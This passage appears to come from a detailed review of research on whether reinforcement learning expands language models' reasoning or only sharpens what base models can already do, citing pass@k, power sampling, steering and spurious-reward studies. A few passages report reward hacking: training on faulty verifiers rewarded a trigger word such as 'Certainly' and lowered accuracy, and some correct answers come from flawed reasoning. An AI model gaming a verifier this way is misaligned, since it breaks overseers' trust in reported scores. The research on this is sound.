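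A base model's outputs vary more than a reinforced model's at the same temperature, which might give it an unfair advantage when both models get many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the reinforced model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. The reinforced model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model, so lost randomness explains only part of the gap.

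### How much depends on the algorithm and the length of training?

To rule out a fault in one algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. They trained on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested on 821 similar held-out ones. After a short run, the six reinforced models had a pass@1 between 23.8% and 28.1% on the test problems, compared with 10.2% for the base model. Coverage at $k = 256$ had barely changed, at 67.0% to 69.7% compared with 69.1%. Three of the six scored slightly higher than the base model, and on MATH500 all six did, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, so base models do not always have higher coverage at large $k$.

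The loss became clearer as training went on. These are the GRPO results, in percent:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

This fits the prediction that reinforcement makes a policy stronger but less varied. But the run also made about 29 passes through its 2,000 training problems (450 steps of 128 problems each). Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems and by only 3 on the test problems. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from overtraining on a small set of problems, which a larger set could reduce.

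To measure how much of the base model's ability each algorithm left unused, Yue and colleagues also subtracted the reinforced model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. The gap exceeded 40 points for every algorithm. Even if reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing correct solutions more likely, it could still raise single-attempt accuracy a great deal.

### Are the reinforced solutions already in the base model?

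Coverage concerns which problems a model solves, and a reinforced model could solve the same problems by new methods. Yue and colleagues looked for new methods using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. For a solution $y$ of $T$ tokens to a problem $x$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{-1/T}$$

A perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to an average probability of 80% per token. For each of two AIME problems, the experiment used 16 solutions from the 7-billion-parameter base model and 16 from its reinforced version. The base model assigned the reinforced model's solutions about the same probability as the more probable of its own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could readily have produced the reinforced model's solutions.

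Two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and perplexity is also poor at detecting rare insights. If a solution has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, its perplexity is 1.25. If one of those tokens instead had a probability of 1 in 10,000, like move 37, the perplexity would rise only to 1.26. The test is good evidence that reinforced solutions are written in a way familiar to the base model, but it cannot rule out that a solution's success depends on a single unlikely step.

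Distillation widened the model's coverage, unlike reinforcement. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate R1's solutions, and the resulting model clearly beat its base model at every $k$. Another group had applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, and its coverage did not widen. This is some evidence against the AlphaGo story repeating itself in language models. But R1 had itself been through reinforcement learning, so its solutions may contain things it discovered during that training. It had also started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, which probably covered far more problems than a model with 7 billion. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

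### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One objection to pass@k in mathematics is that enough attempts will produce lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once. If base models guess more than reinforced ones do, the crossing curves may be weak evidence about reasoning.

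Yue and colleagues anticipated this. Their main reply is that the curves also cross in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing is close to hopeless. They also read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%:

| Benchmark | Base model: problems with at least one correct chain | Reinforced model: problems with at least one correct chain |
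|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |

For the AIME check, the researchers first removed problems that looked guessable. They asked the base model to answer without reasoning and dropped problems it got right sometimes, but less than 5% of the time. Eighteen of the 30 problems remained, and the curves looked much the same as before.

These checks suggest that base models can often reason correctly on hard problems, but the checks cover few problems, and there is no sharp line between sound and lucky reasoning. For example, one of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct answers a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving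 the right answer, 73. Whether this counts as sound reasoning depends on how strictly the reader treats the arithmetic errors.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure that June. Their CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. It uses the same estimator, with the number $d$ of such attempts in place of $c$:

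$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

People could not read so many long solutions, so another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, graded them. It judged each chain several times, and the results are reported under three rules, which require at least one, a majority, or all of the verdicts to be favourable. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

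Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reinforced version of it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the reinforced model and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had also found. Under the stricter CoT-Pass@K, the reinforced model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised the solutions. The stricter measure made little difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model already reasoned correctly within a few attempts. The reinforced model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

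The AIME results are the best evidence in this exchange that reinforcement can expand the set of problems a model solves by sound reasoning, but they depend on the grader. A base model writes less tidily than a reinforced one, and a grader that mistakes untidy reasoning for wrong reasoning would lower the base model's curve. Three voting rules reduce the effect of random errors but would not remove a consistent bias like this. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

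Wen and colleagues add a mathematical argument that supports a weaker conclusion than their experiment does. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with a correct chain, $\alpha$ the chance that a correct chain leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a flawed one does. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected advantage of an attempt with a correct chain is

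$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

and that of an attempt with a flawed chain is $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training favours correct reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. But if $p$ is zero, there is no correct chain to reinforce. The theorem therefore explains how reinforcement can improve the quality of reasoning that the model already produces occasionally, which is still sharpening.

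The same applies to the gap at $K = 1{,}024$. A base model that reasons its way to the answer once in 5,000 attempts has about an 18% chance of doing so within 1,024. If a reinforced model does so reliably, whether it has made a discovery depends on whether 5,000 attempts count as feasible.

Guessing also inflates the scores of reinforced models. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and found that the share of correct answers reached through correct reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

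Programming problems should settle the question, since models can rarely solve them by guessing, but the evidence conflicts. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, which reported that reinforcement learning improved pass@k for $k$ up to 1,024 and gave the model a lasting lead over its starting model on a newer version of LiveCodeBench. Yue and colleagues, testing other models, found that the starting models overtook the reinforced ones as $k$ grew.

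### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also raise its score by finishing more answers within the token limit, since an answer that is cut off normally earns nothing. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, measured this effect in 20 released reinforced models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All 20 started from "thinking" models, which already write long chains of thought. Thirteen of those starting models were distilled versions of R1, so imitation had probably widened their coverage before reinforcement began. Yue and colleagues had tested only one such pair of starting and reinforced models in detail, on a programming benchmark.

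Each model made eight attempts at each problem under a fixed token limit. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, with 671 harder physics problems and 276 recent competition problems as checks. Yang splits the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the change that comes from reaching an answer within the token limit.
- Reliability is the change that comes from being right more often once finished.
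- Reach is the change that comes from problems the starting model finished all eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

If $U$ is the set of problems that the starting model finished eight times without success, $U'$ the same set for the reinforced model, and $N$ the number of problems, then

$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{q \in U} \text{pass@1}_{\text{reinforced}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U'} \text{pass@1}_{\text{starting}}(q)\right)$$

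A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will miss it in all eight attempts about two times in three, so each model will appear to solve some problems that the other cannot. Subtracting one side's count of these wins from the other's corrects for luck. In one comparison on physics, the reinforced models had 128 such wins on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and failed each time. The starting models had 153 wins in the other direction.

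Five of the 20 models show how differently the gains can arise. The last four columns give each model's change on physics, in percentage points, at roughly the token limit it had in training.

| Reinforced model | Starting model's finished attempts | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion) | 45% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| DeepMath (1.5 billion) | 94% | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
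| QuestA (1.5 billion) | 98% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| AceReason (14 billion) | 99% | +0.6 | +4.5 | +1.0 | +6.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 (32 billion) | 98% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores across physics and MATH-500. Much of that gain disappears when the starting model gets more tokens. On the problems where reinforcement helped most at 4,000 tokens, the reinforced models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability, which rose on physics in all 16 such pairs. A reinforced model can therefore make a large and useful benchmark gain without solving any problem that its starting model cannot.

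Reach never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the reinforced model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got 56 more attempts at 121 of them and solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 disappeared when both models produced fresh solutions, 9 differed only in the form of the answer, and 3 were real. Reading the other 23 cases without further sampling turned up 2 more real ones. In total, 5 of the 144 cases (3.5%) were real, and most of the apparent discoveries resulted from taking only eight samples.

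The low figure for reach depends partly on its definition. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves at least one of its eight attempts unfinished, the problem counts towards finishing and reliability instead. In a repeat of 16 pairs, such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the token limit was generous and a third where it was tight. For ProRL v2, counting them towards reach would raise it from almost nothing to 6.7 points. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved only 37 of the 84 such cases in the tight group and 6 of the 72 in the generous one.

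Yang defends the definition by looking at individual steps. Language models compared successful reinforced solutions with failed ones, named the step that made the difference, and searched the starting model's other attempts for it. They found it in 56 of the 57 cases where one step was decisive. This is good evidence that the models rarely acquire new facts or techniques, although no person checked the findings. It is weaker evidence against discovery, because in many of these attempts the starting model wrote the decisive step and then failed to carry it through, or made a mistake elsewhere. As with the ten improbable moves in Go, a model can be able to write every step and still almost never combine them. A reinforced model that combines them reliably may have discovered a solution without learning any new step.

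A small training experiment is consistent with the low reach. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, and its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%. Its success rate on 293 other hard training problems and its score on a separate test set did not change. The training lasted no more than 60 updates, so the experiment provides little evidence about long runs, and some researchers report that those do expand coverage.

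### What open models can show about frontier systems

The largest models in all three studies have 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size of R1's base model. Wen and colleagues explain that most research on RLVR stops at that size because of the cost. The training runs are often small as well. Yue and colleagues' 450 GRPO steps produced about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. The tests use single answers to problems in mathematics, physics and programming, whereas developers in 2026 also train models on long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction could provide the new experience their models lacked.

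Results from open models show that a large gain in pass@1 does not imply wider coverage. A frontier system's higher benchmark score after reinforcement is therefore weak evidence of discovery unless someone has also sampled the starting model many times. But the open results don't set an upper limit on what reinforcement adds at greater scale. A bigger base model covers more problems, which leaves fewer to discover on any given benchmark. It also produces more partly successful attempts on harder problems, which gives reinforcement more to build on. Nobody can tell from 32-billion-parameter models which effect is stronger.

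It is also unclear whether reach grows with model size within the tested range, and Yang leaves the question open. Yang finds more reach in four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters than in any smaller one. Some of this difference comes from a strict answer checker, which rejected correct answers in an unexpected form more often for larger models. A more lenient grader lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4 but did not lower it for the 7-billion-parameter models.

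For most closed systems, outsiders can sample the finished model but not the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, so only the developer can compare the share of problems each solves at least once in many attempts. DeepSeek has released both V3-Base and R1-Zero, so anyone who can afford hundreds of long attempts per problem can make the comparison at 671 billion parameters.

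## Why does reinforcement learning mostly reweight what the model could already do?

GRPO can strengthen only what the model produces during training, and it learns nothing from a problem unless some attempts succeed and others fail. Take a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is

$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 0.016$$

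The other 98.4% of groups have no effect on the update. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

When a single success does turn up, the group's mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-0.0625}{0.242}\approx 3.87,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.0625}{0.242}\approx -0.26$$

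The model would need about 63 groups of attempts, on average, to produce one success. In the longest run by Yue and colleagues, the model made only about 230 attempts at each training problem. It had a 21% chance of solving a problem at least once if its success rate on that problem was 1 in 1,000, and about a 0.02% chance if the rate was 1 in a million. AlphaGo's self-play avoided this difficulty because every game had a winner.

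### The best policy under a penalty

A second calculation shows what training would do if it could find every solution. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, here taken to be the starting policy. Write $p_0(y)$ for the probability of solution $y$ under the starting policy, $r(y)$ for its reward and $b$ for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

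$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

over all policies $\pi$. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ has the same value for every $y$. That means $r(y)-b\log\big(\pi(y)/p_0(y)\big)$ is constant, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the best policy is the starting policy with the odds of success multiplied by $e^{1/b}$. For $b=0.1$ the factor is about 22,026, and a success rate of 0.1% becomes

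$$\frac{0.001\times 22{,}026}{0.001\times 22{,}026+0.999}\approx 0.96$$

A success rate of one in a million becomes only 2.2%, and a probability of zero stays at zero however weak the penalty.

This is literally reweighting, but a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so a weaker penalty allows much larger changes. With $b=0.04$, the factor is about 70 billion, and a one-in-a-million solution becomes nearly certain. In practice, the sampling problem is the tighter limit, since training can't reward a solution the model never produces.

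The calculation also treats each problem separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on problems it sometimes solves can therefore raise its success rate on a problem it has never solved. Yang's small training experiment showed no such effect, but it was very short.

Repeated updates also matter because each one changes what the model samples next. If developers take the reinforced model as the new reference and train again with $b=0.1$, the probability of the one-in-a-million solution rises from 2.2% to 99.8%. Developers can also put easier problems first so that the model becomes able to solve harder ones. The arithmetic explains why a short run on a fixed set of problems should mostly reweight what the model could already do, but it doesn't rule out discovery in a longer run.

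Faulty verifiers can be used to test this account because they reward unwanted behavior. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. The damage depended on how much the word improved the reward and how often the model used it at the start of training. Accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier, 0.6% when the word was "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening "Certainly". Reinforcement learning amplified whatever the verifier accepted, provided the model already produced it often enough.

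### Can sharpening alone reproduce the gain?

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, sharpening the base model directly should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without any training. They sampled from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}$$

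With $\alpha=4$, the value they used, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Unlike the penalised optimum, this formula contains no reward, so it helps only if the model's most probable texts also tend to be correct.

Sampling at a low temperature is a simpler form of sharpening that raises each next-token probability to a power separately, so it can favour different text from the power distribution. Suppose a model begins with "a" 40% of the time and can then continue in only one way, while it begins with "b" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations. The most probable text begins with "a", at 40% compared with 30% for each of the others. With $\alpha=4$, low-temperature sampling produces "a" only about 16% of the time because it sharpens the first token's probabilities without considering what follows, whereas the power distribution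 produces it 61% of the time. This example is adapted from Karan and Du, who describe the power distribution as having an implicit bias towards planning because it weights each token by the continuations it leads to.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du used a standard approximation called Metropolis–Hastings. Their sampler writes a draft, cuts it at a random point, rewrites everything after the cut, and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing how probable the two are. It does this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, up to 3,072 tokens. They estimate that an answer takes about nine times as many tokens as usual.

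These are their single-attempt results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. GRPO trained on mathematics only.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling from the base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain, but lowering the temperature alone recovers 67%. Some of power sampling's wins over GRPO came where GRPO had done poorly. For example, GRPO lowered the HumanEval score of a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a newer power sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

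In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the original sampler on harder problems (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Power sampling recovered essentially none of this gain. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, slightly below ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, reached 13.3% with much less computation. A variant that resampled only where the predicted difference between the two models was largest scored 9.8% across all 120 problems.

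The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Karan and Du measured their headline gain against plain sampling, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a baseline temperature of 0.6, which is already a mild sharpening. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues also found that power sampling improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Karan and Du found that power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by 5.8 points. Sharpening therefore seems to help with problems that the base model solves fairly often, and to do little for harder ones.

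The failure on AIME could still be partly due to the sampler. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is often very probable under a language model, so a procedure that looks for probable text may get stuck in it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, cuts the draft where the model is most uncertain about the next token instead of at random, and reports better results. Nobody appears to have run that version on Zhang and colleagues' test.

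### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models. At every position, they compared the base model's most probable next token with the reinforced model's. They let the base model sample the next token unless the two differed, in which case they inserted the reinforced model's choice and let the base model continue from there. The models disagreed on about 4% of the tokens.

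| What writes the answer | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, taking its own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, taking the reinforced model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Reinforced model | 19.3% | 100% |

The 90.5% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them a Llama pair.

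This result is hard to reconcile with uniform sharpening. Raising next-token probabilities to a power never changes which token is most likely, and at every disagreement the reinforced model's most likely token differs from the base model's. Sharpening at those positions would make the reinforced model's token less likely in most cases. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the third condition in the table, in which the base model uses its own most likely token. That added 1.5 points to the effect of the opening word, whereas the reinforced model's choices added 5.2. Power sampling over complete texts can in principle reorder tokens, as in the example with "a" and "b", but in this test it did not find the choices that mattered.

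The base model still wrote 96% of the text. Once it had started on a correct approach, it could do most of the algebra and bookkeeping that a competition solution needs. A few early changes can also affect everything that follows. Solutions with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the reinforced model's and almost twice as long as the base model's.

The opening word is the clearest case. The reinforced model nearly always begins "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often starts calculating at once. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably steers the base model towards the kind of training text that works through problems slowly. The effect is not very stable, though, since forcing "Alright, I" gave a score of only 11.6%, and the base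 model's own score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated runs.

Imitating the reinforced model's other visible habits lowered accuracy. The model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%, and when they combined a similar rule with the "Alright" opening, it fell to 0.3%. In one successful solution, the borrowed "Wait" comes just after a total of 809 and leads to a check for double counting. A rule that inserts the word where nothing needs checking interrupts sound reasoning. Most of the borrowed tokens were less conspicuous than "Wait". In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the 9,099 changes were ordinary differences in wording.

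The 4% figure can understate the contribution of reinforcement, since 4% of a 6,200-token solution is about 250 choices. The base model might make each important choice now and then but almost never combine them, as with the ten improbable moves in Go. The small share of borrowed tokens therefore doesn't establish whether the base model could have produced the solution on its own. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own experiment.

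### Habits that pretraining supplies

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among things the model already does, two models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two such models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both with PPO for 250 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

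Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' outputs: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, especially the first two. To test whether this caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed the habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on chains of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at 30% to 35%, so longer outputs alone were not enough.

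The most informative version of the experiment fine-tuned Llama only on solutions with wrong final answers, and Llama improved just as much during reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning had evidently helped by supplying habits rather than correct answers to Countdown, and reinforcement learning then kept the useful ones. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Llama also caught up with Qwen after extra pretraining on web mathematics chosen for these habits. In AlphaGo's terms, the quality of the imitation stage largely determined how much reinforcement learning could add, at least for small models on one puzzle.

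Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for such habits inside the network. They grouped the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind they found a steering vector, a fixed direction that makes such sentences more likely when added to the base model's internal activations. They then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to choose which vector to apply and when.

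For four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models, steering the base model at 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gain on three mathematics benchmarks. For four models trained by distillation, steering recovered 11%. Random vectors applied at the same tokens made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This agrees with the finding that distillation widens coverage and short reinforcement learning runs do not.

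The conclusion is somewhat weaker than the average suggests. On the two harder benchmarks, steering with a few directions recovered 83% to 107% of the gain for the two smallest models but only 49% to 60% for those with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The vectors also do not come purely from the base model, because Venhoff and colleagues optimised them to predict the reasoning model's next token. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models might also reflect a failure to find good vectors.

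Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast using a different method. They traced which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were active on competition problems before and after training. SFT and distillation activated many new heads, which stayed active. GRPO switched a few heads on and off as the reward rose and fell, and ended with a small set. But disabling the new heads in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model raised its AIME 2024 score from 40% to 53%, so newly active heads are not necessarily useful.

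### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some evidence for reweighting comes from training with rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. They also report a gain of at least 15 points from rewarding wrong answers. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the gain must have come from what the model could already do or from the way the test measured it.

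Random rewards can move a model in a consistent direction, even though the advantage of every attempt is zero on average and the pushes up and down should cancel. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, the limit GRPO places on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with a probability of 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so clipping limits only its falls, which stop at 72%. A token with a probability of 1% can hit the limit in both directions. Random pushes then add up to a small net rise for tokens that were already likely, which sharpens the model without any information from the reward.

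Other researchers dispute this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on random rewards as conflicting and cites experiments in which such rewards either didn't consistently improve performance or reduced it.

The effect of spurious rewards depends heavily on the model family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Much of Qwen's apparent gain only raised it to the score it already reached without the chat template, the standard text wrapped around a question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds evidence that Qwen models had memorised test problems. After training with spurious rewards, Qwen got better at completing partial MATH-500 problems, but not partial problems from the newer LiveMathBench. Qwen3-8B showed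 the same signs of memorisation, while LLaMA and OLMo models did not.

The effect also occurs in models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) made the rewards random and also replaced the mathematics problems with strings of random tokens. The result for an OLMo-2 model depended sharply on whether the random tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction contains no problem to solve, but it can prompt behaviour that some random updates then reinforce.

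Low starting scores inflate gains from real rewards too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations, and argue that the papers understated what the base models could do. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 75.9%, but Karan and Du measured 49.8% for the same model by plain sampling. About 45 points of the gain could therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form. In the run Gupta and Joshi cite, the model still reached 72.0% when the reward was flipped on 40% of the questions, although a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

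In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded a small Qwen model both strictly, requiring the right answer in the prescribed format, and leniently, requiring only the right answer. A short GRPO run raised the strict score much more than the lenient one. The run mainly amplified internal features linked to step breaks, operators and answer delimiters. Adding those features to the base model raised its strict score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the reinforced model's 17.5%. When they restarted training and continued for 2,000 steps, the lenient score also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting improved before reasoning, so short runs probably understate what reinforcement learning can teach.

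Most of the models in this dispute belong to the Qwen family, and many of the tests use MATH-500. When a Qwen model improves on MATH-500, the gain is weak evidence of new ability, because random rewards can produce most of it. It is also weak evidence against new ability in other models or on other tests. On Llama models, random rewards mostly failed but true rewards still worked, raising Zhang and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B from 46% to 59%.

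### Fewer routes to the same answer

The penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so a solution that was three times as common as another should stay three times as common. Training should therefore remove wrong answers without reducing the variety of correct ones, but real training runs don't preserve the proportions among correct solutions.

Policy gradients don't behave like this on the way to the optimum, because a common solution gets reinforced more often than a rare one. The simplest model has one adjustable score $\theta_i$ for each possible outcome, with probabilities $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Let $s$ be the total probability of success. For two correct solutions, the average update changes the gap between their scores at a rate proportional to

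$$(p_1-p_2)(1-s)$$

The ratio of the more common solution to the rarer one keeps growing until the model succeeds every time. Suppose the model starts out producing one solution 3% of the time and the other 1%, and fails the remaining 96%. By the time it succeeds 99% of the time, the ratio has grown from 3:1 to about 93:1. The reward doesn't correct this, because it is the same for both solutions. A penalty for drift would move the ratio back towards its starting value, but only if the penalty were strong enough and training went on long enough.

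Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the loss on Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution to a puzzle. They drew 320 attempts per puzzle at several points in two training runs and calculated the share of distinct solutions that appeared.

| Training run and step | Pass@1 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 9.7% |
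| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

The base model's figure is low because fewer than 3% of its outputs had a valid format. Variety therefore rose while the model learned the format, then fell by two thirds. It was still slightly higher at the last PPO step than at the start, so the sharp fall applies only to the later part of training. Variety also fell on puzzles the model could still solve. Only 31% of the individual solutions it found at step 50 appeared again at step 275.

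Zhou and Li traced the loss to the opening of each solution (the first number and the first operation). Per token, the PPO run changed probabilities 16 times as much before the first calculation as after it. When they supplied the opening, the late model completed the solution in 21% of attempts, compared with 2% when it had to choose the opening itself. With the same help, the step-50 model completed the solution in 11% of attempts. Training had made the model better at carrying out these solutions but less likely to start them.

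This fits the fifth prediction from AlphaGo, that reinforcement makes a policy stronger but less varied. It also suggests that much of the variety is recoverable, since the model can still complete solutions it no longer starts. Zhou and Li blended the weights of some of the late model's layers with those from step 50 and got 37% more of the valid solutions with no loss in pass@1.

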